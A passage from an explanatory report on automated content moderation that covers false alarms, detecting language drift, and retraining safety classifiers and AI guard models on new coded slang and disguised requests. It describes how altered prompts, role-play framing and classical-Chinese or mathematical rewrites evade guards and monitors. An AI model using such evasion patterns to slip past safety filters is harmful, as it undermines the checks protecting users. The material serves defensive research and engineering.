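| Guard, difficult test | 91.4% | 26.2% | 183 | 2,568 | 14 |
| Word list | 100% | 100% | 200 | 9,800 | 49 |

Even the first guard would flag more than twice as many innocent posts as harmful ones. To flag equal numbers of each with the same recall, it would need a false positive rate of about 1.8 percent. A real guard might well fall between the first two rows, because harmless posts that contain a known code look more like harmful posts than most harmless text does, but are seldom as confusing as deliberately difficult test cases.

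Developers can make this calculation before they deploy a filter. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial safety tool, estimates the tool's precision when 1, 5 and 10 percent of content is harmful. It uses the lower confidence limit for recall and the upper one for the false positive rate, so that a small test set doesn't make the tool look better than it is.

Flagging 14 innocent posts may be acceptable if the filter only adds a crisis line number, since a false alarm then does little harm. But if the filter deletes the post or suspends the account, even 2.3 may be too many.

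### The dispute over broader flagging

One argument for broader flagging is that it could protect the people whom coded abuse targets. The Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech* describes two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. One, a video about Brazilian footballers, had over 22,000 views. The other was a comment calling for racist disorder in Ireland. Users reported both posts, 74 times in all, but Meta's automated systems and human reviewers left them up. Meta removed them only after the Board selected the cases. The Board told Meta to audit its training data periodically and add new hateful uses of emojis.

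CyberWell goes further and asks Meta to flag and remove posts that combine certain emojis and keywords. This is much better than blocking an emoji everywhere, because a larger share of these posts is harmful. If that share were 40 percent (an invented figure), a guard with the error rates in the second row would flag about four innocent posts for every ten harmful ones, instead of 140. About three in ten of its removals would still be wrong, which is a strong reason to have people check flagged posts before removing them.

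Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, York and McSherry (2026) argue in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that automated systems repeatedly misjudge the same vulnerable groups, and that software should help human moderators, not replace them. They cite leaked Meta documents according to which the company's terrorism detection wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77 percent of the deletions were wrong, not that Meta deleted 77 percent of all nonviolent Arabic posts. They also quote a principle that companies should automate removals only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the accuracy of the process.

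Language models could reduce false alarms, but they might also make the remaining ones harder to avoid. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report on moderation and human rights, points out that most platforms adapt an existing model instead of building their own. If a model that several platforms share misreads a community's slang, they could all remove the same harmless post.

Both sides want moderators to consider context, but they disagree about phrases whose context leaves room for doubt. One is "From the river to the sea", which some people understand as a call to destroy Israel and others as a call for Palestinian rights. CyberWell, in another of its *Policy Recommendations*, urged the Board to prioritize the real-world harm caused by the phrase. According to The Forward, the Board instead examined three posts, found signs of solidarity with Palestinians and no attack on Jewish people,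 and declined to recommend a general limit on the phrase.

The evidence on false alarms supports the Board's approach to removals. It doesn't justify ignoring codes, because the emoji cases show that ignoring them also harms people. A platform can search broadly for possible abuse and still require stronger evidence before deleting anything.

### Expiry dates, context and appeals

An operator can give each listed term an expiry date. On that date, staff would label a random sample of recent posts containing the term. If only 4 of 200 posts are harmful, the true share of harmful posts is unlikely to be much above 5 percent, and deleting every match is hard to defend. Since some people keep using old codes, a match could still prompt a review without triggering removal.

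Reviewers also need to see the original post, not just the flagged words. CyberWell describes users who posted rat and devil emojis under a Jewish influencer's family photo for Rosh Hashanah, the Jewish New Year. A rat emoji under a pest-control video would mean something else. But *Harm Is Behavioural* acknowledges that using more context exposes more ordinary private speech to analysis.

Meta told the Oversight Board that it uses language models for a second opinion, mainly on posts that other systems have already flagged for removal. This can rescue harmless posts, but it can't find abuse that the first system missed. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write that more advanced models may prevent false positives, but that AI systems still struggle with coded language. They call for regular audits of actual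 performance.

Appeals help only if the operator also corrects the word list. A news story, *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups*, describes a political cartoon about police violence in Colombia that Meta had added to a database of images to remove automatically. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98 percent won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the database until the Oversight Board took up the case. A word list could fail in the same way. To prevent this, an operator could suspend automatic removal for any term after a set number of successful appeals.

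The EFF wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly, and users to be able to explain the context. But operators can't tell from appeals how often a filter is wrong, because many people never appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases than average. Operators also need to check random samples of removed posts.

Operators must also decide how much to tell people whose posts they remove. If they named the word that triggered a removal, people writing about abuse wouldn't have to guess which words are safe, but people who post abuse would also learn which word to replace.

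## How systems notice that language has shifted

Moderators mostly review posts that a filter has flagged or that users have reported. When people switch to a word the filter doesn't recognize, many of their posts stop reaching reviewers, so nobody records them as mistakes. In the earlier example of users switching to a new word, reviewers would have confirmed 40 harmful messages before the switch and 30 afterwards, even though the amount of harm stayed the same. An operator relying on the logs could mistake the filter's additional misses for a fall in harm. The operator can't calculate recall from the logs, because that requires the number of harmful messages the filter missed.

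Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that if a classifier's accuracy falls from 95 to 80 percent, there is no error signal until someone labels its recent inputs, which may take days or weeks.

A company's records can differ greatly from what is on its platform, as they did at Twitter. Its transparency report for the second half of 2021 presented hate speech as one of the categories it acted on most. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues took representative samples totaling 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and had three trained native speakers label each tweet. Five months later, 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online. The researchers blame a shortage of human reviewers more than the limits of detection, and they didn't count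 coded language separately. Finding the gap still required a sample drawn without regard to what Twitter had flagged.

Test data can have the same blind spot. If researchers collect only posts that contain known hate words, a filter could get a perfect score without recognizing any new term. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes a dataset collected without a list of known hate words. For every 100 hateful posts with a known hate word, the dataset had about 15 without one.

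### What each signal can detect

Operators can look for signs of change that don't depend on the filter's flags. Each has its own blind spots.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| New or suddenly frequent words | New spellings and coinages, such as "seggs" | Old words with new meanings, and very rare terms |
| Changes in how people use a known word | "Camping" in posts about abortion | Coded meanings that make up a small share of uses |
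| Distance from the training data | Unfamiliar subjects and ways of writing | Harmful messages that resemble harmless training examples |
| The filter's scores and uncertainty | A rise in posts that the filter scores as risky or borderline | Mistakes made with high confidence |
| User reports | Harm that bothers someone who understands it | Content its audience wants, and codes outsiders don't notice |
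| Random samples reviewed by people | Harm of any kind, flagged or not | Rare harm, and codes the reviewers don't know |

Counting words takes little computing power, but most words that suddenly become common are harmless, like the names of new products or "coronavirus" in 2020. A word can also gain a hostile meaning without becoming more common. Of the 19 words in the lexicon that Franzese and colleagues compiled, 15 appeared more often in the old newspapers than in the modern posts. "Swine" appeared 37,265 times in the newspapers and 237 times in the posts. The two archives are too different to compare frequencies fairly, but a program that flagged only rising counts would have missed most of these words.

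Other tools look for changes in meaning. A language model converts each use of a word into a vector that reflects its context, and the tool then measures how far the recent uses are from the older ones. With m older uses u and n recent uses v, the average distance is

D = (1 / mn) · Σ_i Σ_j d(u_i, v_j)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two uses of a word are 0.2 apart on average when they share a meaning and 0.6 apart when they don't. If a new meaning completely replaces the old one, D, the average distance between old and recent uses, rises from 0.2 to 0.6. But if only 2 percent of recent uses are coded, D rises to 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.208, which is easy to mistake for noise. Franzese and colleagues criticize standard methods for assuming that a new meaning replaces the old one throughout the population. A tool that groups similar uses might find the coded 2 percent if the code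 appears in noticeably different sentences.

A filter's own scores are another cheap signal. Leong's monitor compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. If F(s) is the share of messages that score s or less, the monitor raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two curves,

max_s |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|,

exceeds a threshold. In the main test, 800 simulated streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The monitor raised an alarm in every stream, although in 68 of them the alarm came before the switch.

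New slang would seldom cause such an abrupt change. When Leong simulated streams in which only some messages changed, the monitor detected the shift in at least 80 percent of trials only once 20 percent of messages had changed. Two methods that add up small deviations over time needed only 4 percent, but took more than 900 messages to detect the shift. Only 0.29 percent of tweets in the Twitter samples were hateful, so even if all their writers had adopted a new code, the share of changed tweets would have stayed well below 4 percent. A more sensitive threshold would cause more false alarms, which are already a problem. When Leong ran the first monitor on harmless prompts from five different sources, its false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent.

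The monitor also depends on the filter's scores changing when the new messages arrive. Leong tested it on 22 harmful prompts that an automated attack had altered until the filter scored them as safe. The monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the scores looked like those of harmless prompts. Slang that a filter scores as harmless would be just as hard for the monitor to detect.

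Uncertainty has a similar weakness. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) slightly altered the vectors that a toxicity classifier received, to imitate an update to the language model that produces them. Accuracy fell to about 52 percent, barely better than guessing, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier was more than 80 percent confident in 72 percent of its mistakes. Slang doesn't change vectors in this way, so the exact figures won't apply to it. But a filter that has learned "snow" only as a word for weather could easily be confident and wrong about a message offering cocaine by that name.

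Users may recognize coded language that a filter misses, so their reports can help reveal it. But Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that people seldom report content they went looking for. At Pinterest, the image-sharing platform where they work, the measured share of views going to prohibited content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Someone who understands a dealer's slang may be a customer, and in a private chat with an AI assistant there may be nobody else to make a report. Reports also accomplish little if reviewers don't act on them, as with the racist monkey emojis that Meta left up.

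### Measuring distance from the training data

Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, sells a guard classifier that businesses use to screen conversations with AI systems. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the company looks for kinds of harm that the guard hasn't learned. A separate model converts each conversation x into a vector φ(x). The system finds the ten training examples with the most similar vectors, N(x), and calculates a novelty score:

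s(x) = (1/10) · Σ_{x′ ∈ N(x)} (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

This is the mean cosine distance from φ(x) to the ten nearest training examples. It is 0 if all ten vectors point in the same direction as φ(x), and 0.15 if their average cosine similarity to φ(x) is 0.85.

The system sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the same score calculated for every training example, with each example excluded from its own neighbors. It recalculates the threshold whenever the training data changes, so a subject that the guard has since learned no longer counts as new.

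The threshold is set so that about 1 percent of the training examples score above it. If a million new conversations resembled the training data, about 10,000 of them would also cross it, even though the language had not changed. At a minute each, one person would need over four working weeks to read them. The system therefore groups similar conversations into clusters and passes a cluster to Sangfor's security staff only when it has at least 30 members. The staff decide whether the cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise, and a confirmed cluster starts retraining.

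Suppose 200 other conversations use a new drug term and half of them cross the threshold. Those 100 would be only 1 percent of the conversations above it, but they could form a cluster because they resemble one another. If only 50 conversations used the term and half crossed, the largest possible cluster would have 25 members, too few to be sent to staff. A rare term can therefore go unnoticed even when most of its uses look unusual. Different spellings could cause the same problem by splitting one term across several small clusters.

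The system can miss a familiar word with a new meaning, no matter how common that meaning becomes. For example, "Any snow this weekend?" would probably be close to training examples about the weather, so it would score below the threshold. A thousand similar messages would also score below the threshold, and the system clusters only messages that score above it. The score is therefore better at detecting new subjects than new words for familiar subjects.

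*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes another guard that updates itself when it receives unusual inputs. The guard uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the center of the training data, adjusted for how widely the data varies in each direction. Ming and colleagues tested it on six new threats. For two kinds of misinformation, the text looked so ordinary that the guard never started an update. For the other four threats, it marked 20 to 60 percent of the examples as unusual.

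Ming and colleagues measured how well Sangfor's guard performed after retraining, but not how many of the threats its novelty score had found. They write that Sangfor learns about new kinds of harmful content mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed the guard letting gambling requests through. They consider automatic detection of new disguise methods unreliable, so staff collect examples from customer feedback, their own testing, research papers and security forums.

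### DriftGuard

A system can also run several monitors at once. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses five, some with two measures. Each monitor compares a recent batch of comments with an older reference batch, and the system updates the classifier if any measure exceeds its threshold.

The researchers ran two tests. In the first, they trained a toxicity classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, and tested it on comments from 2017. In the second, they trained it on a toxic-comment dataset from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of difficult examples gathered to expose classifiers' mistakes. Only the first tests change over time, because the second switches to a dataset with a different style and different label meanings.

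| Monitor | Measure | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global change | Difference in the frequencies of short letter sequences | 0.30 | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
| Identity-related harm | Share of comments labeled as attacks on identity | 0.005 | +0.0325 (alarm) | no labels |
| | Average identity-attack score | 0.01 | +0.0313 (alarm) | no labels |
| Uncertainty | Average entropy of the predictions | 0.03 | +0.0065 | +0.2188 (alarm) |
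| Toxic risk | Average predicted probability of toxicity | 0.03 | −0.0007 | +0.1409 (alarm) |
| | Share of comments predicted toxic | not stated | −0.0011 | +0.1653 (alarm) |
| Missed harm | Share of all comments that are toxic and missed | 0.005 | +0.0123 (alarm) | +0.1311 (alarm) |

For a predicted probability p, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 when p is 0.5 and close to 0 when the classifier is nearly certain.

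In the Civil Comments test, the global monitor stayed far below its threshold even though attacks on identity had become more common. This can happen because the monitor averages over all the text. If attacks on one group doubled from 1 to 2 percent of comments, the other 98 percent could look the same, and the overall frequencies of letter sequences would hardly change. The threshold may also be too high, since even replacing the whole dataset with DynaHate didn't set off the monitor.

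All three alarms on Civil Comments relied on human labels for identity attacks or toxicity. No measure that an operator could calculate without labels exceeded its threshold. Xin and colleagues suggest that a live system could use delayed reviews or disagreement between models instead, but their experiments used the true labels. The test is good evidence that measures of global change can miss a local rise in harm, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing labels.

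After an alarm, DriftGuard updates the classifier on 800 recent examples chosen for the mistakes they are likely to correct:

- 280 toxic comments that the classifier rated least toxic
- 200 toxic comments about identity that it was likely to miss
- 200 harmless comments that it rated most toxic
- 120 comments that it was most uncertain about

DynaHate has no identity scores, so the researchers filled its second group with other high-ranking examples. The update trains only a small number of added parameters and the final classification layer. For comparison, the researchers also updated the classifier on 800 random examples, balanced between toxic and harmless. The table shows average recall on toxic comments over three runs.

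| | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.8453 | 0.7107 |
| Random examples | 0.8501 | 0.8171 |
| Selected examples | 0.8777 | 0.8523 |

The selective update raised recall by about 3 percentage points on Civil Comments and 14 on DynaHate. We can calculate the false positive rates from the published accuracy and the share of missed comments. On Civil Comments, the rate stayed at about 21 percent, so the updated classifier caught more harmful comments without flagging a larger share of harmless ones. On DynaHate, it rose from about 63 to 71 percent, which means the updated classifier flagged most of the harmless examples.

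Some of the gain may come from how the decision thresholds were set rather than from training on new examples. Xin and colleagues chose each classifier's threshold to reach a recall of 0.85 where possible, using old data for the original classifier and recent data for the updated ones. The selective update's recall on DynaHate was 0.8523, almost exactly the target. Testing the original classifier with a threshold set on recent data would have shown how much the new examples added.

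The comparison with random examples is also uncertain. On Civil Comments, missed toxic comments made up 4.99 percent of all comments after the random update and 6.11 percent after the selective one. But the selective update had higher recall, so its figure would be the lower one if both were tested on the same comments. Dividing each figure by the share of toxic comments missed implies that 33 percent of the test comments were toxic for the random update and 50 percent for the selective one. The DynaHate results have a similar mismatch. The figures for the original classifier and the selective update are consistent, so the comparison between those two is more reliable.

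### Getting labels from random samples

Pinterest samples content every day, whether or not its moderation system has flagged it, so the sample can include violations that the filter misses. Dobi and colleagues give items with more views and higher risk scores a greater chance of selection, then correct for this in the estimate. If two images have the same number of views but risk scores of 0.90 and 0.01, the first is about 90 times as likely to be selected, so the second counts about 90 times as much each time it is selected. In three policy areas, samples chosen using risk scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen without them, for the same number of labels.

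A new coded term may have a low risk score, so it would rarely enter the sample. Because it still has some chance of selection, the estimate stays correct on average, but the low chance makes it less precise. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores much less accurate in a simulation, the estimates stayed close to the true value, but their confidence intervals became 63 percent wider.

A language model labels most of Pinterest's samples, and even a tiny false positive rate matters when violations are rare. If 1,000 of every million views go to prohibited content, a model with 90 percent recall finds 900 of them. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it also wrongly labels 999 harmless views. The measured share is then 0.19 percent instead of 0.10. If staff know the recall r and the false positive rate f, they can recover the true share from the measured one:

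true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

The labeling model can also go out of date. If new slang lowered its recall to 60 percent, it would find 600 violations instead of 900, and the measured share would fall by about 16 percent although the true share hadn't changed. Correcting the measured share using the old recall wouldn't help. Pinterest has people check a random part of each day's sample and regularly tests the model on new examples labeled by policy experts.

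Small operators may not be able to afford enough labels. Detecting a drop in recall from 80 to 70 percent takes about 290 harmful messages from each period, by the same calculation as for the chat assistant test. If 0.29 percent of posts are harmful, as in the Twitter samples, an operator would have to label about 100,000 random posts from each period. *NaijaHate* (2024) describes a random sample of 30,000 Nigerian tweets, of which about 0.16 percent, or 48, were hateful. Those 48 were more varied than the hateful tweets in the training samples, so even a sample too small to measure recall can reveal kinds of hate that a training set lacks.

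### Experts, communities and dated test sets

Reviewers can label a post correctly only if they understand it. In the test of Generation Alpha slang, professional moderators understood far fewer expressions than young people did. If those moderators labeled a random sample of posts, they would mark some harmful ones as harmless, and the operator would underestimate how many harmful posts the filter misses.

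The expertise needed to recognize coded language depends on the type of language. In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) studied 13,780 Reddit posts about climate change that used coded language likely to evade detection. They conclude that general readers can learn to recognize euphemistic labels, but only domain experts can recognize misused scientific jargon. The harm ratings came from a language model, and although its ratings agreed substantially with expert consensus, they are only indirect evidence of what human readers notice.

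An operator could let people report terms as well as posts, giving each term's meaning, an example and roughly when they first noticed it. Staff would need to check these reports against actual use, because people can misunderstand another group's slang or try to get it blocked. Reporting should work best for terms that a community wants outsiders to understand, such as slang for distress or insults aimed at its members. To learn the codes of drug dealers and extremists, an operator would have to rely on researchers, former members or the people these groups target.

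Once people have identified and labeled such terms, developers can put them in dated test sets. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) built one, *HateDay*, from 240,000 random tweets posted on a single day in 2022. Average precision, which summarizes a classifier's precision across all levels of recall, was 87.2 percent on test cases written by researchers, 40 percent on existing academic datasets, and 9.4 percent on the random tweets. Part of the gap arises because hate speech is rare in the random tweets. A single day can't show change over time, but researchers could label another day's tweets by the same rules and compare recall and false positive rates.

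A smaller test would do for words that keep their ordinary meaning. Franzese and colleagues propose testing moderation systems with their lexicon, which gives 117 definitions for 19 words, 73 neutral and 44 derogatory. Developers could collect posts containing "snowflake" from each year, have people label the meaning, and count the insults the filter misses separately from the weather posts it flags. A few hundred labels per word and year might be enough, but the test works only for words someone has already noticed.

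## Retraining filters on new language

Suppose a platform's staff have confirmed that its filter misses posts offering cocaine as "snow". They could label those posts harmful, add them to the training data and retrain the filter. The new version would probably catch similar posts, but it might also start flagging weather reports or get worse at detecting unrelated harms, such as threats.

### From a confirmed failure to a release

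The staff first describe what the filter missed, give real examples, and state what doesn't count as harmful. For "snow", the harmful posts would be offers to sell cocaine and requests to buy it. Posts about skiing, news reports about the drug trade, and posts by people recovering from addiction would be harmless. Without a written definition, different annotators would probably label the same posts differently.

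A few dozen real posts are seldom enough for training, so developers collect more or generate them with a language model. Collected posts show how people use the word, but a search for "snow" would return mostly posts about the weather. A language model can write thousands of examples in a few hours, but if its training data didn't include the slang, it can only imitate the examples in its prompt.

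Annotators have to label every new example and relabel old ones whose meaning has changed, which is slow, so Piet and colleagues tried having a detector label its own training data. The detector flags attempts to bypass a chat model's safety training. The researchers first trained it on one month of human-labeled prompts. Each week after that, they had it label the new prompts and retrained it on those labels as if they were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the weekly retraining reduced the share of missed attempts from 4 to 0.3 percent on prompts from ten months of 2023. It worked as well as retraining every week on human labels.

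The method works when new attempts resemble old ones closely enough for the detector to label most of them correctly. Piet and colleagues found that it fails on completely new kinds of attempts. They also assumed that the correct label for a given text never changes, which isn't true when an old word takes on a new meaning. A filter trained only on examples where "snow" means weather would label the cocaine offers harmless and then be retrained on those wrong labels.

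Developers need to choose harmless examples as carefully as harmful ones. Suppose they add 500 harmful posts containing "snow" and 500 harmless posts on random subjects. The filter could label all 1,000 correctly just by checking for the word "snow", and would then flag weather reports. If the harmless posts also contain "snow", that shortcut no longer works, and the filter has to use the rest of the post. Developers call such harmless posts near-boundary examples because they closely resemble harmful ones.

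After retraining the filter, the developers run regression tests to check whether it still does what the old version did. They need separate test sets for the new term, its harmless uses, and each kind of harm that the filter already detected. They also have to put all near-copies of a post in either the training set or the test set, because a test post that differs by one word from a training post is a poor test of how the filter will handle new posts.

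A filter's average score can hide a decline on one kind of harm. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions of Meta's Llama Guard on 23 risk categories based on Instagram's policies. Average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 on hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third and fourth versions. Meta also changed the underlying language model between versions, so retraining may not be the only cause.

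Developers can then run the new version on live traffic before letting it block anything. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this with the guard for its customer service agents. During this "shadow mode", the company looks for legitimate requests that the guard's rules don't yet cover. Keeping the old version available lets an operator switch back quickly if the new one causes trouble.

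### Forgetting and replay

The quickest way to update a filter is to continue training it on the new examples alone, but this can make it worse at detecting older kinds of harm. Training changes the parameters the filter uses to detect those harms, and nothing in the new examples penalizes the decline. *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems* (2025) calls this loss by its standard name, catastrophic forgetting.

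Continual learning methods try to prevent this. A common one is replay, in which developers store a small sample of old examples and mix them into each update. Training then minimizes the error on both groups:

total error = error on new examples + error on stored examples

When the retraining data includes some old examples, the filter can't reduce its total error by getting better at new examples and much worse at old ones. Developers can also retrain on all the data they have ever used. This preserves older abilities better, but each update takes more computation than the last.

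In *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a BERT-based detector forgot as it learned new ways of altering toxic comments, such as repeating letters or abbreviating phrases. They trained it on nine types of alteration, one after another, then tested it on all nine. Half the test comments were toxic, so guessing would be about 50 percent accurate.

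| Training method | Accuracy on the first type | Accuracy on the last type | Average over nine types |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate detector for each type | 81.2% | 90.8% | 85.0% |
| One type after another, no replay | 54.3% | 91.7% | 65.6% |
| One type after another, with replay | 82.5% | 92.0% | 83.3% |
| All types together | 85.4% | 91.1% | 86.4% |

Without replay, the detector became good at the latest alterations, but its accuracy on the first type fell by 27 points, from 81.2 percent to barely better than guessing. This would matter in practice because some people keep using old codes after others have moved on.

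The experiment also showed that a detector learns little about alterations it hasn't trained on. One trained only on repeated letters was 84 percent accurate on that type but between 50 and 51 percent accurate on each of the other eight. So updating a filter for last month's respellings might not help it catch next month's, at least with a small and fairly old model like BERT.

### ContiGuard

*ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, presents a system to reduce forgetting. The researchers used the same nine types of alteration. Seven change the words themselves, and two surround the unchanged words with distracting or authoritative-sounding text. The dataset, DynEscape, has about 38,000 comments, with 2,584 for training, 430 for validation and 1,294 for testing in each type. The researchers altered harmless comments in the same ways as toxic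 ones, so a detector couldn't succeed by treating every odd spelling as toxic.

ContiGuard adds three things to a BERT classifier. The first is an explanation from GPT-4o-mini of what the altered comment might mean and which parts could be toxic. The classifier converts the comment and the explanation into vectors, x and a, and combines them:

f = (x + w · a) / (1 + w)

The weight w depends on how much the two vectors differ. It ranges from 0, where the explanation has no effect, to 1, where the explanation counts as much as the comment.

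Next, a feature-learning step looks for the parts of the combined vector that help separate toxic from harmless comments. Training reduces the influence of any part that pushes the scores for both labels in the same direction, because it doesn't help tell them apart. This is meant to stop the classifier from relying on incidental details, such as which letter someone repeated.

Finally, replay mixes stored comments of earlier types into each update and keeps their vectors close to those the previous version of the filter produced.

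The researchers introduced the nine types in four different orders and averaged the results. The middle column below shows accuracy after the first update, and the last column shows average accuracy on all nine types at the end.

| Method | After the first type | After all nine |
|---|---|---|
| One type after another, no replay | 84.2% | 78.3% |
| GEM, the best of eight existing continual learning methods | 83.9% | 81.0% |
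| All types together | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| ContiGuard without explanations | 83.1% | 82.0% |
| ContiGuard without stored comments | 87.2% | 84.7% |
| ContiGuard without feature learning | 86.2% | 85.7% |

ContiGuard ended 8.2 points above plain sequential training. Most of its advantage over the other continual learning methods came from the explanations, which those methods didn't receive. Without the explanations, ContiGuard was only one point better than GEM. They added about four points after training on the first type, before there was anything to forget, so they seem to have helped mainly by making altered comments easier to understand. Replaying stored comments did more to prevent forgetting. Without replay, accuracy fell by 2.5 points over the sequence instead of 0.7.

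These declines measure forgetting only roughly, because the later averages include types that may be easier or harder than the first. The standard measure compares accuracy on each type just after training on it with accuracy on the same type after all training is finished, but Kang and colleagues don't report it. They report that more than 80 percent of the features that mattered for earlier types remained important, but a detector could keep those features and still make more mistakes.

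The amount of forgetting without replay is also uncertain. For one order of the nine types, the 2024 paper reports a final average of 65.6 percent for plain sequential training, while the 2026 paper reports 79.5 percent. Several other methods have identical results in both papers, and the 2026 paper doesn't explain the difference. If the higher figure is correct, plain sequential training ended about 6 points below training on everything together, instead of 21.

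The order of the alterations represents the passage of time. All the comments come from one existing collection, and the researchers used a program to make every alteration, so the subjects, names and meanings don't change as they would over several years. None of the nine types of alteration gives an ordinary word a new coded meaning, the kind of change GPT-4o-mini's explanations would probably help with least.

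Kang and colleagues also tested ContiGuard on NoisyHate, a collection of human-written alterations. It did better there than on DynEscape, probably because the alterations were milder. A version that classifies posts without requesting explanations also did well and processed about 220 posts a second. But NoisyHate doesn't test later language either, and repeated training on difficult examples doesn't necessarily help with posts from later years, as RoBERTa-dyna's flat scores on dated Reddit posts showed.

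### Sangfor's update system

Sangfor has used a largely automated version of the update cycle on a commercial guard since April 2026. Ming and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, describe six rounds of updates to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A round starts when staff confirm a new threat, either a new way of disguising requests or a harmful subject that the guard doesn't know. Staff supply a written description of the threat and at least 30 examples. They keep this step manual partly to make it harder for outsiders to corrupt the training data.

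Three language models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1, write about 4,000 examples, half of them harmful. In most rounds, half are in Chinese and half in English. If the threat is a new disguise, the system works out rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to both harmful and harmless ordinary requests, which teaches the guard that the disguise alone doesn't make a request harmful.

If the threat is a new subject, all the harmless examples are about that subject too. In the gambling round, the harmful examples included a request for betting advice, and the harmless ones included a question about how banks detect illegal money flows. If the harmless examples had been about cooking or travel, the guard could have succeeded by flagging every mention of gambling.

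A validation component checks each example's format and label against rules based on the staff's description. It then runs the current guard on every example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guard gets it wrong at least once or the guard's average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The system keeps all the hard examples and some easy ones, because a guard trained only on its past mistakes can start making the opposite mistakes. It keeps more easy examples of the label that the guard already handles well.

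Ming and colleagues tested this selection in the gambling round. The counts below are calculated from their published rates and the size of the test set.

| Training examples from the round | Number | Harmful missed, of 357 | Harmless flagged, of 399 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 0 | 205 | 71 |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 36 | 35 |
| Hard and selected easy examples | 2,740 | 4 | 6 |
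| All examples | 4,000 | 11 | 8 |

Leaving out the easy examples clearly made the guard worse. Its results with the selected set and the full set differed by only nine messages, which could be due to chance, so the main benefit of selection is a smaller training set.

**Training and routing.** The system doesn't continue training the current guard. It starts again from the original language model and trains on everything retained so far, including data from earlier rounds. It then chooses what to do next based on F1:

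- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, it generates new examples.
- If F1 is at least 95 and hasn't fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier threat, it releases the update.
- In all other cases, it gives the guard extra training that concentrates on its remaining errors, then tests it again.

The 5-point limit compares each version only with the one before it, so several small losses in a row can pass. F1 on requests rewritten in classical Chinese, one of the threats, fell in three consecutive releases, though by only about 1.4 points in total. The rule also doesn't cover general benchmarks, so an operator would need to monitor those separately.

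This table shows the guard's F1 on each threat before the first round and after the sixth.

| Threat | Before | After six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous advice presented as safety tips | 61.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.2 |
| Requests framed as role-play | 84.1 | 97.9 |
| Requests written as mathematics | 58.0 | 97.0 |

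The guard still detected earlier threats after training on new ones. It scored 96.7 on the classical Chinese requests right after that round and 96.2 five rounds later. Its average F1 on six general safety benchmarks rose slightly, from 85.3 to 86.8, and the largest loss on any of them was 0.2 points.

The updates also reduced false positives. In the gambling round, recall rose from 43 to 99 percent while the false positive rate fell from 18 to 1.5 percent. In the role-play round, the original guard already caught 97 percent of the harmful requests but flagged 67 percent of the harmless ones. The update reduced that false positive rate to 1.7 percent. For the general benchmarks, the paper gives only F1, so we can't tell whether false positives changed.

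A round took about 16 hours: 2 hours of staff time, 5 to generate examples, 3 to check them and 6 to train. The two rounds that needed extra training took about 24 hours. Sangfor's manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours per threat. Between April and June 2026, the system updated the guard to meet the company's own release standard on 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. Ming and colleagues attribute the failures to the language models that generated the examples, which are weak in such languages. The system could fail in the same way on slang newer than those models.

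These are good results, but Sangfor's staff built the main test sets, partly from messages that the guard had misclassified. This makes the starting scores look worse than they would on ordinary traffic. The test set for dangerous advice also has only 184 messages.

The researchers added three test sets based on published attacks. These contain only harmful messages, so precision is always 1 and recall can be calculated as F1 / (2 − F1). By this formula, recall rose from about 60 to 89 percent on the classical Chinese attacks, from 70 to 94 percent on role-play and from 56 to 86 percent on mathematical notation. The guard had therefore learned patterns that apply beyond Sangfor's traffic, but it still missed 6 to 14 percent of the attacks in each set.

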